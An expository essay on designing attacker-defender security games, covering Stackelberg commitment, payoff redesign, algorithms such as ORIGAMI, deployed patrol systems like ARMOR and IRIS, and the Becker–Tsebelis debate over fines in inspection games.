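# Designing the Rules of Attacker-Defender Games: How Changes in Structure Shift the Equilibrium

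## Attacker-defender games and the parts a designer can change

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which one party protects things of value, another tries to harm or take them, and each party's best choice depends on what the other does. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used one to assign armed officers to flights (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*). The US Coast Guard later used one too. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, estimate that these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million, though their co-author Milind Tambe helped develop the systems. The academic literature is large. *A review of attacker-defender games*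 (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from fifteen years.

Researchers usually take the payoffs in these games as given and look for the best way to place the guards, as Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Designing the Game to Play*. But a defender can often change the game itself, for example by raising a fine, bricking up a door, announcing the patrol odds in advance, or keeping quiet about where the valuables are. In *Game Theory Meets Network Security*, Zhu and Rass (2018) describe this as the freedom to "shift the equilibrium", which is roughly the pattern of attack and defence that the two sides settle into. They also define security in economic terms, considering a system secure once attacking it costs more than leaving it alone, so that even a hostile attacker has nothing to gain.

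### One guard, two targets

A game has players, moves each player can choose from, payoffs, and information, which is what each player knows when choosing. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, so a player prefers 8 to 4 and 4 to −1. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) also lists the assumption that players are rational, meaning that each player picks whatever best serves their aims, even if those aims are harmful.

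Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B, but can stand at only one of them. The attacker can strike one target or neither. Attacking A gives the attacker 8 if A is unguarded and −2 if it is guarded. Attacking B gives 4 if B is unguarded and −1 if it is guarded. Not attacking gives 0. The defender loses 10 if the attacker strikes an unguarded A, 4 if the attacker strikes an unguarded B, and nothing if the target is guarded.

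| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | attacker −2, defender 0 | attacker 4, defender −4 |
| Guard at B | attacker 8, defender −10 | attacker −1, defender 0 |

The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker gains 8 where the defender loses 10. Real conflicts are often like this. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who cares more about wrecking infrastructure and a defender who cares more about civilian casualties. Korzhyk and colleagues mention a target's propaganda value, which may matter a great deal to the attacker and hardly at all to the defender.

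A guard who always stands at the same target leaves the other open, and an attacker who has noticed will strike it. If the guard always stands at A, the more valuable target, the attacker strikes B and gains 4, and the defender loses 4. Always guarding B is worse for the defender, because the attacker then strikes A and gains 8, and the defender loses 10. In both cases the attacker is playing a best response, the choice that gives a player the most given what the other player does.

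So the guard has to be unpredictable. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "stand at A". A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, and the probability that a target is protected when the attack comes is that target's coverage. If coverage is *c*, an attack is worth *c* times the guarded payoff plus (1 − *c*) times the unguarded one. Say the guard stands at A on 70% of days, drawn at random, and the attacker knows the odds but not the day:

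- An attack on A is worth 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8 = 1.
- An attack on B is worth 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 4 = 2.5.

The attacker goes to B and finds it unguarded seven times in ten. The defender's expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 4 if the defender always guards A.

Randomizing helps the defender only if the odds fit the payoffs. If the guard chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, an attack on A is worth 3 to the attacker and an attack on B is worth 1.5. The attacker therefore goes to A, and the defender loses 5 on average, which is more than the defender would lose by always guarding A. The best probability of guarding A in this example is between 50% and 70%.

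The arithmetic is the same with more guards, but the plans get more complicated because one patrol may protect several places. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and two patrol plans. The first plan protects targets one and two, and the second protects targets two and three. A defender who uses each plan half the time covers targets one and three with probability 0.5 and target two with probability 1.

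Choosing the guard's odds well reduces the damage in the two-target game but cannot stop the attack. An attack on A is worth nothing when coverage *c* satisfies −2*c* + 8(1 − *c*) = 0, which gives *c* = 0.8. B also needs coverage of 0.8, so the defender would need 1.6 guards and has only one. No way of posting the guard therefore makes this system secure in Zhu and Rass's sense. If a caught attacker lost 8 at A and 4 at B, instead of 2 and 1, coverage of one half at each target would be just enough, and a single guard could provide it.

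### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

How the two sides play depends on what each can see before choosing. If both choose at once, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices in the guard's game has this property. If the guard is at A, the attacker prefers B, so the guard prefers B too. The attacker then prefers A, and the guard prefers to return to A. An equilibrium therefore requires both sides to randomise.

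If the defender chooses first and the attacker watches, the predicted outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described contests between a leader and a follower in 1934. The defender commits to a strategy, which means adopting it in a way that the attacker can see and believe, and the attacker then plays a best response. Here too, the attacker knows the probability of each defensive choice but not which one the defender will use that day. The definition must also specify which target the attacker picks when two are equally attractive. In the "strong" version, which is standard in this field, the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. This assumption favors the defender, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender can generally make the attacker strictly prefer that target by changing the probabilities slightly.

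The order of play also affects what each player needs to know. A defender who commits first has to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker can ignore the defender's payoffs because the attacker sees the defender's odds. When both choose at once, the attacker has to work out those odds from the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues think it is much harder to justify assuming that the attacker can do this in practice.

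Papers differ on whether attackers can really see the odds. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026), which deals with defences that keep changing a system's configuration, argues that defensive strategies often stay the same once deployed, so an attacker can study them patiently. Korzhyk and colleagues are less sure, because surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to count. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* acknowledges that in its own case watching is probably not enough to reveal the odds, because real attacks are too rare. It still assumes that the attacker knows them, arguing that a defence built for a stronger attacker may hold up better and that the attacker might get the defender's code by capturing a drone or hacking a computer.

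### Choosing the rules

Game theorists usually take the rules of a game as given and work out how players will behave. In mechanism design, the designer chooses the rules so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. Chremos and Malikopoulos explain this with a story from the economist Eric Maskin about dividing a cake between two children, Mary and Bill, so that each is content. An adult who cuts the cake in half may fail, since Bill might think Mary's piece is bigger. The adult can instead let Bill cut and Mary choose. Bill knows that Mary will take whichever piece looks bigger to her, so he cuts as evenly as he can, and the adult never has to find out how either child sees the cake. Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Leonid Hurwicz and Roger Myerson for this theory.

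A security designer usually starts with an existing building, network or law. The task is then game redesign, which means changing an existing game's payoffs, moves or information, at a cost, to obtain a different equilibrium. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) studied a designer who is not one of the players, dislikes how they play, and incurs a cost for changing the original payoffs only when the changed outcomes actually occur. A large change can therefore cost the designer little, as when a harsh penalty stops players from making the penalised move.

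*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. One player picks top or bottom, the other picks left or right, and whatever the first player wins, the second loses. The first player wins 2 at top right and nothing anywhere else. The designer wants the players to choose top left, but when the second player goes left, the first has no reason to prefer top because both moves give zero. The designer can make top left the only equilibrium by giving the first player either a bonus of 1 at top left or a penalty of 1 at bottom left.

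Redesign can also change who profits from a game without changing how people play it. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) examines a simplified form of Morra, a finger-guessing game, in which one player loses an average of a twelfth of a point per round even when both play perfectly. The paper computes the smallest change to the payoffs that makes the game fair while keeping the odds of each move the same in equilibrium.

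The designer's problem therefore has two levels. Write *s*₀ for the structure of the game as it stands and *s* for a structure the designer could put in its place. The upper level is:

choose *s* to maximise *V*(*s*) − *C*(*s*, *s*₀)

*C* is the cost of changing the old structure to the new one, and *V*(*s*) is the defender's expected payoff at the new game's equilibrium. The design problem is bilevel, meaning that it has another problem nested inside it, which here is finding that equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, this lower level is itself nested, because the defender chooses probabilities while anticipating the attacker's response. In Shi and colleagues' model, the defender is also the designer, first setting the payoffs within a budget and then placing the guards.

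Because of this nesting, a designer has to let both sides readjust before counting the benefit of a change. When the guard tosses a coin, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 5 on average. Walling off A completely saves only 3 of that if the guard keeps tossing the coin, because the attacker switches to B, where the defender still loses 2 on average. If the guard then moves to B permanently, the wall saves the full 5, because the attacker's payoff from attacking B is −1 and the attacker stays at home.

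Han and colleagues add a term for predictability to their version. A game can have several equilibria, and the designer of such a game does not know which one the players will reach. In the cases they solve, Han and colleagues require a structure with exactly one equilibrium.

### An opponent who has agreed to nothing

Shi and colleagues call their problem mechanism design in an unconventional setting because most textbook designers face people with private preferences, while the payoffs in most security models are public. Han and colleagues make much the same distinction. Consent is probably the bigger difference for anyone who has to protect something real.

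Bidders in an auction choose to take part, and by doing so they accept that the auctioneer decides what counts as a bid, who wins and what the winner pays. The auctioneer therefore sets nearly all the rules of the game. Bidders who dislike the rules stay away, which hurts the auctioneer, so textbook mechanisms have to leave participants at least as well off as they would be if they stayed out. For a security designer, by contrast, the best result is that the attacker stays away, so the designer tries to make attacking worse for the attacker than staying out.

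The attacker has not agreed to any rules, and the designer controls only some parts of the game. The defender can set the guard's odds, and perhaps the fine and the locks, but not the attacker's goals, allies or tools. The designer also cannot rely on asking the attacker for information. An auctioneer can write rules under which bidders do best by stating honestly what an object is worth to them, but the 8 and the 4 in the guard's game are the defender's guesses about an attacker who would rather keep the defender uncertain.

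Attackers can also redesign the game. Ma and colleagues use the same mathematics to model benevolent and malicious designers. Han and colleagues consider an intruder who tampers with payoffs, and they suggest that a defender who diligently catches small changes makes tampering less worthwhile, perhaps until the intruder gives up.

The attacker might also make a move that isn't in the table, such as bribing the guard or attacking a third building. The equilibrium doesn't account for such moves because it is calculated only from those in the model.

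### Security by design

The classic statement of this difficulty in computer science is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It reports that in penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems, users had managed every time to write programs that reached information they had no right to (the key page is reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017, for a university security course). Saltzer and Schroeder connected this with the negative character of the requirement, since a secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorised acts, including those its builders never thought of. No complete method for excluding flaws existed, so they offered eight principles drawn from experience. These are the root of security by design, which means building protection into a system's structure from the start instead of adding it after attacks.

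Several of the principles are easy to restate in terms of games. Under "fail-safe defaults" a system refuses access unless some rule grants it, so the attacker normally cannot make a move that the designer forgot about. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter. "Least privilege" gives each program and user only the rights the job requires, so an intruder who takes one over gains less. "Open design" rules out any protection that depends on the attacker's ignorance of the mechanism; only keys and passwords stay secret. This is very close to the Stackelberg assumption, in which the attacker knows the probabilities of the defender's moves but not which move is drawn. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that some people disagreed with open design, especially those used to military security,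 who argued that a secret design makes penetration harder and detection more likely.

The phrase has since moved into government policy. Ten agencies from several countries signed *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a document from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In a post about it, CISA wrote of the need to "bake security into product development" and quoted the US national cybersecurity strategy's claim that end users carry too much of the burden. This raises the question of who bears the losses when protection fails, which the guard's game leaves out. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) want builders of networks of AI agents to build in security too, before attacks on such networks become common.

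In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists four things that a party who controls part of a game can change: what the others observe, who moves first, how the rules set the payoffs, and how the players divide the return. The list for a defender is somewhat different, and nearly everything on it can be changed in the guard's game.

- The order of moves: the defender can publish the guard's odds before the attacker chooses.
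- The payoffs: a heavier sentence makes the −2 at A worse, and moving some of the valuables elsewhere shrinks the 8.
- The attacker's information: a decoy or a well-timed warning changes what an attack on A appears to be worth.
- The available attacks: bricking up the way into B deletes a column of the table.
- The cost of attacking: a lock that takes a day to break lowers the attacker's payoff at that target whether or not the guard is there.
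- The outside option, meaning what the attacker gets by not attacking: a reward for reporting a weak lock lifts it above zero.
- The incentives of everyone else: if A and B have different owners and a break-in at one opens a way into the other, rules about who bears the loss affect how much each owner spends on locks.

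## Moving first: public commitment to a randomised defence

A defender who tells the attacker how often a guard stands at each target gains some influence over where the attacker goes, even though the announcement seems to give something away. The attacker will choose a target with the announced odds in mind.

The defender has to announce the odds but keep the guard's daily position secret. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors, where a player who commits to one move is certain to lose. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy, however, never ends up worse off in equilibrium than in simultaneous play. The defender can always announce the odds they would have used anyway. The attacker's best responses to those odds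 stay the same, so if the attacker settles ties in the defender's favour, the defender does at least as well as before. Sometimes other odds do better still.

### Solving the guard's game

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method for finding the best odds in 2006. The defender's loss jumps when the attacker switches targets, so the defender can't just adjust the odds gradually until the loss stops falling. Instead, the defender takes each target in turn, assumes that the attacker strikes it, and looks for the odds that minimise the loss while keeping that target a best response for the attacker. This is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums, and computers can solve it quickly. The defender solves one program per target and uses the odds that give the smallest loss.

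In the guard's game, the defender loses 10 if the attacker strikes an unguarded A and 4 if the attacker strikes an unguarded B. Let *a* be the probability that the guard stands at A, so the guard stands at B with probability 1 − *a*. The attacker's expected payoff is then 8 − 10*a* from attacking A and −1 + 5*a* from attacking B.

- **Attack on B:** The defender loses 4*a*, so a small *a* is best. But the attacker will choose B only if −1 + 5*a* is at least 8 − 10*a*, which requires *a* ≥ 0.6. The smallest possible loss is 2.4.
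- **Attack on A:** The defender loses 10(1 − *a*), so a large *a* is best. The attacker will choose A only if *a* ≤ 0.6, and the smallest possible loss is 4.
- **No attack:** Both attacks would have to be worth zero or less, which requires *a* ≥ 0.8 and *a* ≤ 0.2 at once. This is impossible.

The defender therefore guards A on 60% of days and B on 40%. Attacking either target is then worth 2 to the attacker. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 2.4 on average.

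Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed that the separate programs can be merged into one. The merged program makes it easy to prove that a leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately suggests a move to each player, and neither player gains by ignoring the suggestion.

### Thousands of targets

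The number of ways to post the guards grows very quickly with the number of targets. Ten guards can be posted among 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, which is too many to list in practice. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided the list by noticing that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is covered. The defender therefore needs to choose only 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target, and can then work out a patrol plan that produces them.

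Their fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, relies on a simple idea. Coverage is wasted on a target that the attacker would not have struck anyway. ORIGAMI therefore starts with the most tempting target and adds coverage until the next most tempting one is equally attractive. It then covers both together until a third is equally attractive, and so on. In the guard's game, this takes two steps:

1. A is worth 8 when unguarded and B is worth 4. Full coverage would lower the value of A by 10, so coverage of 0.4 brings it down to 4, level with B. That leaves 0.6 of a guard.
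2. Full coverage lowers the value of B by only 5, so B needs twice as much extra coverage as A to keep the two level. A gets 0.2 more and B gets 0.4.

The final coverage is 0.6 and 0.4, as before. The algorithm stops when the guards run out, or when one target has complete coverage, because the attacker's payoff there can't fall any further.

In tests with five guards and 20 targets, an earlier general-purpose program took 4.68 minutes on average, and ERASER, another of the new algorithms, took 0.002 seconds. With 25 guards and 3,000 targets, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with 10,000 guards and a million targets, ORIGAMI finished in about an hour and a half. Its speed depends on the assumption that more coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. That might not hold if a guard's presence drew attention to a valuable target.

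ORIGAMI makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible, without using the defender's losses. Those losses matter only at the end, for predicting which of the equally tempting targets the attacker will choose.

### What changes when nobody can see the odds

Suppose now that the attacker cannot see the odds and both sides choose at once. In equilibrium the guard still stands at A 60% of the time, because the attacker will randomise only if both attacks are worth the same. Only the attacker's behaviour changes. If the attacker strikes A with probability *q*, a guard at A prevents an average loss of 10*q*, and a guard at B prevents 4(1 − *q*). The defender will randomise only if these are equal, so *q* = 2/7.

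| | Attacker sees the odds | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of A and B | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Attacker's expected payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the attack falls on A | 0 | 2/7 |
| Defender's expected loss | 2.4 | about 2.86 |

Commitment reduces the defender's loss by about 16% without changing the guard's schedule. The entire reduction comes from keeping the attacker away from A, where the defender has more to lose.

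In the simultaneous game, the attacker can't always attack B, because the defender would move the guard there. The defender is willing to split the guard's time between A and B only if the attacker attacks A with probability 2/7. This probability depends only on the defender's losses, so a heavier penalty for the attacker would not change it. A committed defender can no longer move the guard to B in response, so the attacker can attack B every time.

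### When commitment changes the defence itself

In many games, a leader who commits also plays differently than in simultaneous play. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one of the leader's two moves is worse than the other whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play, the leader never uses the worse move and gets a payoff of 1. Committing to use it half the time leads the follower to respond differently, which raises the leader's payoff to 2.5.

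They proved that this cannot happen in a large class of security games. If the attacker strikes only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, then the defender's best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds in the simultaneous game. Their proof has two parts. First, the defender's equilibrium strategies in the simultaneous game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, which is 2 at its lowest in the guard's game. Second, a committed defender who leaves the attacker with more than this minimum can always do better. For example, guarding A on 70% of days gives the attacker 2.5 at B. The defender can move some coverage from A to B while keeping B the more attractive target, so the attacker still strikes B but meets a guard more often.

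This is useful for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching, because the same odds suit both cases. The dog patrols and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the conditions, since each team covers one place at a time. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly tours that return to where they started.

Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with four targets and one guard, who must cover either the first two or the last two. The attacker has no interest in the last two. The defender gains at least 9 from an attack on the first target but loses at least 2 from an attack on the second. If the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker strikes the second target and the defender loses 2. If the guard instead spends half the time on the last pair, the first target becomes as attractive to the attacker as the second. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour,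 he strikes the first target and the defender gains 9.5. Spending time on the last pair makes sense only if the attacker sees the guard doing it.

They also tested how often the two kinds of strategy differ, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting. When the attacker struck once and each guard covered two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had a best strategy to commit to that was not also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. That share fell to zero as the number of possible patrols grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have many possible tours, although random payoffs may not resemble real ones.

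The difference was much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. In one example, the defender loses 11 from an attack on the first of three targets if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others causes a loss of 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Guarding the first target hardly reduces the damage there, so in simultaneous play the defender leaves it open, the attacker always strikes it, and the total expected loss is 12.5. If the attacker can see the odds of each target being guarded, the defender guards the first two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks to the other targets, and the loss falls to 5. The guard at the first target is useful mainly as a deterrent, so it matters a great deal that the attacker can see the odds.

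### Noise, ties and broken promises

The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even slight errors in observation could eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose the follower is sure which move the leader has committed to, but observes it imperfectly. If the follower sees a different move, it will naturally conclude that the observation was wrong. So the leader could switch moves without affecting the follower's behaviour, and would do so whenever it benefited. The follower can foresee this, so the leader can only believably commit to moves it would have made anyway.

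Bagwell's argument concerned commitments to a single move. As Korzhyk and colleagues recount, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens, and later Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, replied that the leader keeps the advantage when mixed strategies are allowed. If the leader makes each move some of the time, a surprising observation might well be correct, so the follower has a reason to act on it. Giovanni Maggi found that a leader with private information can keep the advantage even when committing to a single move.

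This reply may not fully resolve the question for security. A defender commits to a set of odds, and in Korzhyk and colleagues' larger model the whole set counts as one definite choice. An attacker who was sure of the 60% could dismiss a month in which the guard seemed to be at B too often. At worst, though, noise in the guard's game would return the players to simultaneous play. The defender would then lose 2.86 instead of 2.4, but would have no reason to choose different odds.

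Korzhyk and colleagues also modelled a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker can see the odds. If the best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds in the simultaneous game, they remain an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is. When the two differ, the best choice may match neither. Korzhyk and colleagues leave designing efficient methods to find it to future work.

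Ties are easier to deal with. At exactly 60% the attacker is indifferent, and an unfriendly attacker might choose A, in which case the defender would lose 4. If the guard stands at A on 61% of days instead, attacking A is worth 1.9 to the attacker and attacking B is worth 2.05, so the attacker strictly prefers B and the defender loses 2.44. By making the shift smaller, the defender can bring this loss as close to 2.4 as they like. Theorists also prefer the strong version of the equilibrium for this reason. If the attacker always broke ties against the defender, no probability of guarding A would be best, because the defender could always do slightly better by moving closer to 60% without reaching it.

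A larger shift also protects against mistakes about the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker values an unguarded A at 8.1 instead of 8, a defender who guards A exactly 60% of the time will be attacked there. At 65%, the attacker still chooses B even if they value A at 10. The defender then loses 2.6, which is less than in simultaneous play. A margin is also useful because real attackers may not choose their best target.

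Getting the attacker to believe the announced odds is probably a harder problem than noise, because the defender has a motive to cheat. If the attacker goes to B every time, a defender who secretly moves the guard there loses nothing. An attacker who suspects this will go to A. The defender therefore needs a way to be bound by the announced odds, such as drawing the schedule by computer every day and following it long enough for anyone watching to check. A single announcement from a defender with no record is much less convincing.

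Korzhyk and colleagues mention a case where the promise would be especially hard to believe. Air marshals could avoid having to guard complete tours by travelling as ordinary passengers on some flights. But they would have to commit to doing nothing if someone hijacked one of those flights, and attackers would have to believe them.

### When the defender can buy more protection

The guard's game has only one guard, so the defender can redirect an attack but cannot prevent it. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, studied a defender who can protect any number of facilities, at a fixed cost for each. The attacker can strike one facility, also at a cost, or do nothing. A protected facility is completely safe, and both sides know how much damage each attack would do.

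Wu and Amin's example is a network of three roads on which the average journey costs travellers 17. A successful attack raises this to 20, 19 or 18, depending on the road, so the damage is 3, 2 or 1. Suppose an attack costs the attacker 0.5. The defender can deter it completely by protecting the roads with probabilities of 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2, because the expected damage on each road then equals the cost of attacking and the attacker gains nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of protection. Their formulas give the following results, where the defender's total cost is the cost of protection plus the expected damage.

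| Cost of protecting one road | Chance of attack if both choose at once | Chance of attack if the defender moves first | Defender's total cost if both choose at once | Defender's total cost if the defender moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 2.50 |

When protection is cheap, the defender buys the same amount in both games, but moving first reduces the chance of attack from 55% to zero. At the middle price, a defender who moves first buys more protection than in simultaneous play, and this deters an attack that would otherwise be certain. When protection is expensive, moving first makes no difference, because full deterrence would cost about 3.1, more than the 2.5 the defender loses by accepting an attack.

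Deterrence fails in the simultaneous game for much the same reason that the attacker couldn't always go to B. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would stop paying for protection, and attacking would become worthwhile again. Commitment helps by preventing the defender from cutting the budget after a quiet period.

The exact boundaries between these cases depend on simplifying assumptions. Wu and Amin expect their approach to extend to facilities with different costs and to imperfect protection, but they think attacks on several facilities at once would need different techniques.

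### Patrols at airports, on flights and in ports

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, explain that people easily fall into patterns when they try to produce random schedules. Giving every location equal odds would avoid the patterns but waste patrols on unimportant places. ARMOR weights the odds by the value of each target and by how an attacker would respond. It also allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs, since the police don't know which type they face.

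*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita and Jain, 2009) describes how officers can occasionally override ARMOR's schedule to act on fresh intelligence. Frequent overrides would change the checkpoint probabilities that an attacker observes, so ARMOR warns officers who force a very unlikely combination of checkpoints or forbid a very likely one.

By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. That count measures how much the police used the system and is weak evidence of whether it deterred anyone. The developers also compared ARMOR's schedules with schedules that gave every option equal odds. On one of the days they examined, three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored 1.37 for the defender, while six teams placed with equal odds scored −1.47. These scores use the game's own payoffs and assume an attacker who behaves as the model predicts,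 so the comparison shows that ARMOR solves its model well, but not that the model describes real attackers.

The Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009 to randomise which international flights marshals were assigned to. This scheduling problem is much larger than the airport's, since US airlines were flying about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day when Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote. They tested their algorithms on two sample problems built from public flight information. The larger had about 85,000 possible patrol assignments, and their method solved it in 1.57 seconds, while the older program ran out of memory. They had to invent the payoffs because the real assessments of flight risk are not public, so the tests could measure computing speed but not passenger safety.

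The US Coast Guard uses a system called PROTECT to plan port patrols, starting in Boston. Its developers dropped the assumption that attackers always choose the best target. They also had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols before and after the system came into use. This exercise comes closer to testing deterrence than a computer simulation does, but it still relies on people judging what a real attacker would think.

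Real attacks are too rare for counting them to show whether the patrols work. Suppose that attackers would strike an unpatrolled airport once every twenty years on average, at random times. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 61% if the patrols had no effect and 78% if they halved the rate of attack, so an airport would learn almost nothing about its patrols from a quiet decade. The case for these systems therefore rests mostly on the theory and on their practical advantage over schedules that people write by hand.

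Kim and colleagues propose using the same model to decide where auditors of AI systems should spend their limited time. Auditors might randomly recheck the human feedback that developers use to train a model, or divide expert reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law according to the harm a failure could do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs would be hard to estimate, and no trials yet support the proposal.

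## Changing the attacker's penalties and rewards

A defender can also make attacks less attractive by raising the penalty for an attacker who gets caught or shrinking the reward for one who doesn't. In some games, though, a heavier penalty has no effect on how often people attack. Whether it has an effect often depends on the defender's ability to commit to a strategy in advance.

The standard argument for penalties comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from using their time in some other way. Suppose an offence brings an income of *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum *f*. If *U* measures how much the person values money, the offence is worth

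*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Raising either *p* or *f* lowers this value, which should reduce offences. Because catching and punishing people is costly, Becker looked for the amounts of policing and punishment that minimise society's total loss, not the amounts that would eliminate crime. Police and courts are expensive, whereas a legislature can raise a fine almost for free. According to *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), Becker therefore suggested combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anyone.

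### A fine that changes only the audits

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that this approach treats the police like the weather. People can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because it doesn't depend on who goes outdoors. But the police respond to what people do, and they have little reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

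His main example was a contest between drivers and traffic police, a type of game theorists call an inspection game. Suppose a defender decides each day whether to audit a system, and an attacker decides whether to attack it. An audit costs the defender 1 and always stops an attack. An attack on a day without an audit costs the defender 5 and pays the attacker 4. An attacker who gets caught pays a fine of *F*.

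| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | attacker −*F*, defender −1 | attacker 0, defender −1 |
| No audit | attacker 4, defender −5 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

If the auditor always checks, the attacker stays away and the audits become a waste of money. If the auditor never checks, the attacker always attacks. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, and each side's odds leave the other with nothing to choose between:

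- The auditor loses 1 by auditing and 5 times the attack rate by not auditing. These are equal when the attack rate is 0.2.
- If the audit rate is *q*, an attack is worth 4(1 − *q*) − *Fq*. This is zero, the same as not attacking, when *q* = 4/(4 + *F*).

The fine affects only the audit rate. The attacker's probability of attacking stays the same because it has to keep the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the auditor's payoffs do not include the fine.

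| Fine | Attack rate | Audit rate | Chance of a successful attack | Defender's expected loss | Loss if the defender commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1 | just over 0.50 |
| 16 | 20% | 20% | 16% | 1 | just over 0.20 |
| 36 | 20% | 10% | 18% | 1 | just over 0.10 |

In simultaneous play, a higher fine even lets more attacks succeed, because the auditor checks less often. The extra damage exactly offsets what the defender saves on audits. Tsebelis showed that rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. If the attacker received 1 for staying away, the audit rate would fall again and the attack rate would remain at 20%. He concluded that a designer who wants to reduce offending should change the monitor's payoffs. For example, halving the cost of an audit would halve the attack rate to 10%.

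The last column of the table shows the outcome when the defender commits to an audit rate slightly above 4/(4 + *F*). At that rate, an attack has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker stays away and the defender pays only for the audits. Raising the fine from 4 to 36 cuts the cost of audits by four-fifths, so Becker's advice works for a defender who can commit.

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had argued that it would survive even then, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, people would stop offending and the police would want to patrol less. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied that this is true only if the police can change their minds, which a committed defender cannot do. Keeping the commitment may be hard in practice, though,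 because an auditor, for example, has to keep paying for audits that never catch anyone.

A defender who cannot commit could let the auditor keep the fines. Franckx notes that the penalty leaves the equilibrium attack rate unchanged only if the police receive none of it. If the auditor keeps a fine of 16, the attack rate in the example falls from 20% to about 5% (1 in 21). However, the auditor then profits from offences and might be tempted to provoke or invent them.

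### Large fines and finer choices

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argued that, in simultaneous play, the result holds only if people choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small. They compared the offender to a shopper who finds apples too expensive. If the shop sells apples only in lots of fifty, a lower price may change nothing, but a shopper who can buy single apples might now buy two or three. Many offences also vary by degree. For example, a driver can speed a little or a lot.

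Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in the penalty did not change the probability of offending. Franckx tried to settle the dispute with a model in which a firm chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, and an agency decides how often to inspect but cannot commit to a rate in advance. He found that both sides were partly right. The fines determine which spending levels the firm mixes between, but not how often it picks each.

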